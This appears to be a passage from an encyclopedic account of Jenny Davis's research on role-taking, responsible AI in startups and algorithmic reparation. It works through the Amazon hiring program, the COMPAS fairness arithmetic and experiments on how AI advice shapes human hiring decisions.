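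An AI system produces answers, as the human partners in the experiments with Love did, so researchers can score predictions about it in the same way. The emotional half of role-taking is harder to score. Researchers can record whether someone feels sorry for a robot, but they have no agreed fact about the robot's feelings to compare the response with.

Machines could also provide a good test of the status theory. Love and Davis had attributed women's greater accuracy to their lower status relative to the people they deal with. If that is right, women should lose the advantage with a partner that has no social rank. If they kept it, there would be at least two possible explanations. People may assign ranks to machines, perhaps because many assistants have female names and voices, or women may have formed a habit of attention that they apply to any partner. An experiment that varied both the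 machine's apparent gender and its authority over the participant could help distinguish between these explanations.

The theory also has a practical implication for workplaces that use software to manage people. A delivery driver who gets jobs through an app has a strong reason to work out how the app assigns them, and the manager who bought it has much less reason to. If status works here as Love and Davis say it does between people, the driver will often understand the app better than the manager does, and a company that wants to know how its system affects people should ask the drivers.

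Davis applied the concept to design in a 2024 paper, *Beyond Empathy*, which presents role-taking as a structural approach to participatory design, the practice of involving future users in a product's development. She continued with both subjects in 2025, co-authoring papers on first impressions of a talking humanoid robot and on how human and AI gender bias interact in hiring.

### Startups and the supposed gap

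In startups, the same people often set the terms and write the code. In 2024, Davis published *The Failure-Speed Ethos*, a study of one startup scene that its subtitle calls "glocal", a blend of global and local. A study of one scene cannot show which habits are local and which are common to startups everywhere, though a comparison with a second city would begin to distinguish them.

Her next work on startups was with Lorenn Ruster, a doctoral student in ANU's School of Cybernetics whom she helped to supervise. In ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight* (2026), Ruster describes working with organisations that want to develop AI responsibly but face few legal obligations to do so, because their products are not high-risk systems such as medical devices. Ruster and the staff developed new procedures together, such as a process for deciding which pledges a company can keep. One startup of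 three or four people spent about 18 months on this.

Researchers commonly describe the problem these companies face as a gap between principles and practices. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020), Schiff, Rakova and colleagues offered five explanations for the gap, including the divide between disciplines and an excess of tools, and proposed a broad and flexible form of impact assessment to close it. In the abstract of *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (2023), Davis wrote that machine learning "has long struggled with a principles-to-practice gap" and that her paper "bridges this gap" with the affordance framework.

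Two years later, Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, questioned the metaphor. They observed that the problem persists even though the field already has many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks for bridging the gap. They then treated the metaphor as an artifact, much as Davis treats a fence or a form, and identified three features. A gap implies that principles and practices are separate. A bridge implies that people travel in a line from one side to the other. Both images imply that the two sides stay where they are.

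Ruster and Davis compared these features with fieldwork in three startups that had AI in their portfolios and were reworking their principles and practices. None of the three features fitted, because principles and practices were integrated, the work was not linear, and the organisations' values changed with time and circumstances. In an invented example, a company promises to explain every recommendation its chatbot makes, finds that customers skip the explanations, and changes the promise to a one-line reason with an option to ask for more. Here the practice has changed the principle, which a designer who pictures a bridge from principles to practices would not expect.

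In her doctoral thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster repeats the criticism and suggests a hive or a jazz duet as a starting point for other metaphors. A duet is a better image of mutual adjustment but a poor one for accountability, since neither player has promised the audience what they will play.

The three startups are good evidence that the metaphor does not fit everywhere, but they cannot support the title's claim that the gaps never were. All three were trying to align what they said with what they did, so they are among the organisations least likely to show a gap between the two. In a very small company, the same person may write both the principles and the code. If Ruster's fieldwork for the paper took the same form as the rest of her doctoral research, she helped produce some of the integration that she and Davis observed.

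Larger organisations may well be different. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) reports interviews with 22 experts about transparency and explainability at the BBC, and did find a gap between principles and practice. Practitioners in Davis's study with Orr also described something close to one, with executives and clients on one side and developers on the other. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, take an intermediate position. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, and concluded that apparent gaps arise because institutions and professions lead people to recognise some issues as ethical problems and overlook others. They propose creating ways for the knowledge of affected communities to reach designers and influence what they build.

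A gap can also exist when values are changing. Suppose a company promises to delete recordings of its customers after 30 days, but its backup system keeps them for a year. The promise and the practice differ under any metaphor. The company could remove the difference by changing the backup system or by rewriting the promise to say one year. The second solution is integrated, nonlinear and responsive to circumstances, but it leaves the customers no better off. The startup that spent 18 months on its pledges was worried about this kind of failure. According to Ruster, it saw a problem in committing to something without knowing how to act on it.

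Between 2023 and 2025, Davis's view changed only in that she stopped describing the problem as a gap and gave up the idea that a new framework could bridge it. By the later paper's standard, her 2023 framework is one more bridging instrument. She still believed that good principles often fail to shape products, and she and Ruster wrote in 2025 that "the principle-practice problem persists". Part of the newer view predates the 2023 paper, since she and Orr had described AI ethics as "networked, dynamic, and in flux" in 2020. The 2023 paper may therefore have adopted the term "gap" mainly because its audience of machine learning researchers used it. Ruster also probably influenced the change, as she was first author of the 2025 paper and made the same argument in her thesis.

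The affordance framework does not depend on the metaphor. The company with the recordings could write down what its system refuses and to whom. In the first version, it would write that the system refuses staff access to any recording older than 30 days. An outsider could check that statement against the backups and any later version to see whether the company had changed the system or only what it promised.

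## Algorithmic reparation and the move to Vanderbilt, 2021–2026

Fair machine learning is the research field that defines fairness mathematically and adjusts algorithms to meet the definition. In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Davis, Williams and Yang argued that the field has the wrong goal, and that algorithms should instead redress structural inequality. They also argued that organisations should drop any algorithm that cannot do this.

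Apryl Williams, a sociologist now at the University of Michigan, had edited the 2020 book *Mediated Millennials* with Davis and five others. Michael Yang, the computer scientist of the three, was developing tools to audit how much decision systems reduce inequality.

### The charge of "algorithmic idealism"

Davis and colleagues argue that machine learning reproduces inequality because its data come from an unequal society. Sometimes the data measure the wrong thing, as when developers use arrests to measure crime, although arrests also depend on where the police look. But accurate data can also do harm. If an insurer charges Black men more because they have higher rates of chronic illness, its data may be accurate, but it may still be charging them for the effects of discrimination.

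Davis and colleagues say that researchers in fair machine learning miss this because they assume society is meritocratic. These researchers blame unequal results on biased people and imperfect statistics, and expect better statistics to correct the results. Davis and colleagues call this outlook "algorithmic idealism".

Their alternative combines intersectionality with reparation. Intersectionality treats race, gender, class and other inequalities as entangled and built into institutions. It began as a criticism of laws that overlooked people, such as Black women, who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Reparation means that those who committed a wrong repair it, as when a state pays compensation after a war. Applied to algorithms, it means directing resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived of them, instead of treating everyone alike. Davis and her colleagues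 add that there is no neutral option, because an algorithm that leaves an unequal distribution unchanged helps preserve it.

### Leaving gender out at Amazon

The paper takes three definitions of fairness from a 2018 review by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. One of these, anti-classification, requires an algorithm to ignore race, gender and similar traits, along with any proxies for them.

Amazon's hiring software is the paper's example of how this fails. In 2014 the company developed a program to rank job applicants without considering their identity. But Amazon had trained it on ten years of its own employment data, which was mostly about men, and the program marked applicants down for any sign that they were women, such as a degree from a women's college. Amazon tried to correct this, but other clues to gender kept lowering women's scores, and the company eventually abandoned the program.

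Davis and colleagues propose that Amazon should have designed its hiring program around gender. The program would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, perhaps lower scores for traits that people associate with white men, and adjust for race, age and disability within each gender. If that proved unworkable, they write, employers should not use machine learning to hire.

More recent evidence supports their insistence on considering combinations of traits. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model retrieval*, simulated CV screening and found significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. A bonus for women alone would not help these applicants. But three gender categories, five racial ones, three age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 90 groups, so an employer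 with 900 applicants would have ten per group on average. Ten people are too few to estimate a reliable correction, so the employer would have to set most of the weights by judgement.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had disproportionately received high scores (false positives), while white defendants who did reoffend had disproportionately received low scores (false negatives). COMPAS therefore failed the test of classification parity, which requires a system to make errors at the same rates in every group.

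Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had ignored that the two groups reoffend at different rates. It said its scores met the standard of calibration, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Groups A and B have 100 defendants each. In both groups, 60% of the people with high scores and 20% of those with low scores reoffend, so the scores are calibrated. Group A has 50 high scores and 50 low ones, while group B has 20 high and 80 low. In group A, 20 of the 60 people who do not reoffend had high scores, or 33%. In group B, 8 of the 72 did, or 11%.

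The false positive rate follows from three other quantities:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t,

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and t is the share of reoffenders with high scores. Calibration fixes v at 60% in both groups. But p is 40% in group A and 28% in group B, so the false positive rate and t cannot both be equal across the groups. Short of perfect prediction, no programmer can get round this while the groups reoffend at different rates.

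Davis and colleagues call Northpointe's defence inadequate on technical grounds because the errors remained unequal. The arithmetic does not support this, because calibrated scores produce unequal errors when base rates differ. In the anonymised version they submitted to a 2021 conference, they also write that Black defendants reoffended less often than the algorithm predicted, but a higher false positive rate does not imply that. In the example, the scores predict 40 reoffenders in group A, and 40 people reoffend.

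Their other two objections to COMPAS are better. One is that scores can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate one group's crime. If the police arrest members of group A one and a half times as often as members of group B for the same conduct, a recorded rate of 60% in group A reflects the same conduct as a recorded rate of 40% in group B. The other is that a wrong decision harms some people more than others. Davis and colleagues cite research showing that the damage from prison accumulates for Black defendants and spreads to their families and neighbourhoods, so equal error rates would still leave unequal harm.

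### What a higher threshold would change

For COMPAS, Davis and colleagues suggest requiring a higher risk score before a court treats a Black defendant as dangerous, making bail and parole easier to get, and adjusting the statistics for heavy policing.

Suppose group A's 50 high scorers are 20 people with a 75% risk and 30 with a 50% risk. Under the higher threshold, the court counts only the 20 as high-risk.

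| | Group A, same threshold | Group A, higher threshold | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, and how many reoffend | 50 (30) | 20 (15) | 20 (12) |
| Low-risk, and how many reoffend | 50 (10) | 80 (25) | 80 (16) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 5 of 60 (8%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 25 of 40 (63%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

Fifteen people who would not have reoffended avoid the high-risk label, and so do fifteen who will reoffend. The labels also no longer mean the same thing across the two groups, since "low-risk" now means a 31% chance of reoffending in group A and a 20% chance in group B. The underlying estimates have not changed, and a judge could still see them.

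Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how much harm detention does. Suppose a new offence does 5 units of harm and detaining someone does 2. Detention then prevents more harm than it causes when the risk is above 2/5, or 40%. If detention does 3 units of harm in group A, because families there have fewer resources, the threshold rises to 60%, and the people with a 50% risk should go free. This is a good argument for unequal thresholds, but it leaves out who the victims are. If most victims live near the offenders, group A will suffer much of the harm done by the fifteen additional reoffenders.

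The argument also depends only on an estimate of present harm, not on an appeal to past wrongs. Correcting for over-policing doesn't require such an appeal either, because it makes the measurement of crime more accurate. A researcher in fair machine learning could accept both. Raising the threshold is also a familiar tool, and a slightly smaller increase would have made group A's false positive rate equal to group B's, which is part of what classification parity requires. Reparation differs from fairness here mainly in how far it would go beyond that point, and Davis and colleagues do not say how to decide how far to go.

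### Has fair machine learning failed?

In the paper's abstract, Davis and colleagues write that the field's corrections "invariably fall short", but their two main cases cannot establish this. Amazon's program shows that traces of a trait can remain in the data after the trait itself is deleted, and COMPAS shows that calibrated scores can leave errors unequal. But COMPAS did not have equal error rates, so it cannot show how a system with equal rates would perform. The case against parity therefore relies on the argument about unequal harm, without an example of parity in use to support it.

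Researchers in the field are also less naive than the charge of idealism suggests. Corbett-Davies and Goel criticised all three definitions and preferred to treat people of similar risk alike, using the most accurate estimates available. The objection about arrests still applies to that approach, because it depends on measuring risk accurately.

One of the paper's success stories supports the case for fairness. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, audited facial recognition products by race and gender, and several companies then made theirs more accurate for dark-skinned women. Davis and colleagues cite this as reparative work, but exposing and reducing unequal error rates is what a supporter of classification parity would have wanted. The group's later campaign against any police use of facial recognition fits reparation better, because a more accurate system might only make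 heavy policing more efficient.

### Law, resistance and diffuse harm

Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some laws forbid organisations to collect data on race or gender, or to use them in decisions about jobs, loans and criminal sentences. The difficulty is severe in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex. The proposed weights would be illegal if a court regarded Amazon's ranking as such a test. In 2023 the Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Davis and colleagues reply that legislators should rethink discrimination laws that ignore identity, but this does not help developers who have to comply with current law.

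Dropping the algorithm is legally much safer than keeping it, but no more neutral. Amazon's program learned from people's decisions, so returning to those people's judgement may produce the same bias in a form that is harder to audit.

Public resistance is another barrier. Khari Johnson, in a 2021 report that Our Time Press republished, compared it with the opposition to affirmative action and to critical race theory, the study of how race and power shape institutions. Davis and colleagues also expected a backlash, and traced it to a mistaken belief that society is meritocratic. But people can reject that belief and still object that a man who has discriminated against nobody should not lose points for being male. The best reply is that an uncorrected system also takes points from women who have done nothing wrong, so those who would leave it alone have to defend that choice too.

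Some critics think the proposal is too mild. Charley Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, endorsed the paper's diagnosis but wrote that changing the weights in Amazon's algorithm would not go far enough without an overhaul of power and opportunity in the technology sector. Davis and colleagues would probably agree, since they call any algorithmic solution to a social problem partial and also ask for legal and institutional changes.

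The word "reparation" raises a harder objection. Courts and governments usually award reparations when they can identify a culprit, a victim and a link between them, but structural inequality seldom has a single culprit. Davis and colleagues note that the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Catherine Lu raised this problem, and respond by loosening the concept. They argue that if harm spreads through institutions, language and everyday dealings, redress should spread through the technologies that connect them.

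This makes reparation applicable almost everywhere, but unlike the narrower concept, it doesn't establish who owes reparation or when they have fulfilled that obligation. This matters less for a company like Amazon, whose own hiring helped create the data, than for a start-up that buys a hiring tool and has no such history.

Other researchers use "reparation" differently. So and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, compared lending programmes by how much they could narrow the racial gap in housing wealth, and found that race-conscious ones could narrow it significantly more. By this standard, the size of the gap shows how much remains to be done. Eglash, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Computational reparations as generative justice*, drew on the word's Latin roots, which they translate as "to make generative once again", and focused on the extraction of value from workers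 and nature. A higher score in a hiring program does not obviously count as reparation in either sense, because it gives an applicant a better chance at one job but may leave her community's wealth and its control over what it produces unchanged.

### From a workshop to a book

Davis and Williams spent the next five years developing the idea. In 2022 Davis gave a tutorial called "Contesting Fairness" at the FAccT conference. That autumn she and Williams used a $25,000 university grant to run a two-day workshop in Michigan to start putting reparation into practice. HMI was one of the hosts. The programme, the University of Michigan's *Algorithmic Reparation Workshop* (2022), lists speakers from law, computer science and activism, including Ifeoma Ajunwa, who studies AI in employment decisions, and Sarah Hamid, who campaigns against policing technology.

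The 2021 paper suggested having librarians and archivists, who have long experience with consent and representation in collections, curate the data. It also suggested developing systems with the people they affect. Davis and Williams jointly led a $60,000 Google award for 2023–24 that paired reparation with participatory machine learning, an approach close to the second suggestion. Google funded this work although the paper had cited its image software among the examples of racist results. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Williams has also created and tested "best practices" in algorithmic reparation for technology companies and scholars. In 2025 she and Davis edited a special issue of *Big Data & Society* on the subject.

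Davis and Williams (2026) then extended the criticism from machine learning to algorithmic ethics as a whole in their book *The Injustice of Fairness*, with examples ranging from law and health care to housing and dating. They set out to explain why algorithmic fairness "perpetually fails" and to replace it with repair, using algorithms as the starting point for changing society. The University of California Press scheduled the 174-page paperback for June.

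To justify the word "perpetually," Davis and her colleagues would need cases in which developers met a fairness standard and inequality persisted, preferably alongside cases in which a reparative system did better. Their 2021 paper offered COMPAS, whose scores met the calibration standard while racial disparities persisted, but it did not show a reparative system doing better. They left testing their methods in different settings to future work.

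### Vanderbilt and writing for a wider public

Since moving to Vanderbilt in 2024, Davis has directed graduate studies in sociology and taught a course called AI and Social Systems. According to Vanderbilt University, she co-directs its AI Grand Challenge. She became one of 24 nonresident fellows for 2024–26 at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonpartisan civil liberties organisation in Washington (Vanderbilt University, *Center for Democracy and Technology names two VU Faculty to 2024-2026 fellows*, 2024).

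The center published Davis's essay *Technology as Policy* in 2024. Its subtitle, "Hidden Rules and How to Reveal Them", recalls the concerns of *How Artifacts Afford*. A technology's design can act as a hidden rule. For example, a required address field on a benefits form in effect excludes applicants who have no address.

In *It's Not Optimal*, published in Public Books, Davis and a fellow sociologist review four books on AI from 2024 and find in all of them some value in inefficiency and approximation. One is Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*, which recounts how a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock set a 14-day limit on research on human embryos. Biologists objected that the number was arbitrary because embryos develop at different speeds. The committee knew this but kept the limit because a clear line could reassure the public, and the rule has lasted.

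Four books are weak evidence for the essay's larger suggestion that enthusiasm for optimisation is waning, especially as one of them, Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, is a guide to productivity. Davis and her co-author also relay the sociologist Allison Pugh's view that people often misread each other, and that this matters little for social cohesion because the effort to understand has value in itself. Davis's role-taking experiments measured accuracy, so on Pugh's view they leave out much of what makes role-taking worthwhile. The Warnock story is relevant to Davis's work on reparation, in which she and her colleagues had proposed making gender a primary variable "on which to optimize" and attributed resistance to a mistake about society. The Warnock committee, by contrast, treated public unease as something that a workable rule had to accommodate.

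In February 2026 Vanderbilt released *Vanderbilt Faculty Experts Answer Your Questions on AI*, a video in which Davis and the historian Ole Molvig respond to students. Timothy McNamara, the dean of the college, listed critical thinking, the environment and whether people should be afraid of AI among the topics. Davis has also co-authored the study of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe harm from AI.

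### When people see the algorithm's advice

A person would usually make the final choice after seeing a reparative hiring program's recommendation. *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which Davis co-authored, reports an online experiment on that step. Participants evaluated male and female candidates for a leadership job in electrical engineering, a male-dominated field. The researchers raised or lowered the AI's recommendation for each candidate.

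Higher AI scores made participants rate candidates as more competent and more likeable, and lower scores had the opposite effect. But high scores helped men more than women, and participants' own sexism affected their ratings even when they saw the AI's advice. Getahun and colleagues call these findings preliminary. If they hold up, women would lose some of the benefit of a reparative bonus when a manager read the score.

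An experiment on race in hiring was more encouraging for reparation. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a moderately biased AI favoured either white or non-white candidates, participants did too. A program that favoured disadvantaged applicants might therefore lead its users to favour them as well.

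The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether gender and race really work differently here. Both experiments give employers a reason to look beyond the program's rankings. For example, a company that added ten points to every woman's score would also have to check how many women its managers then hired.
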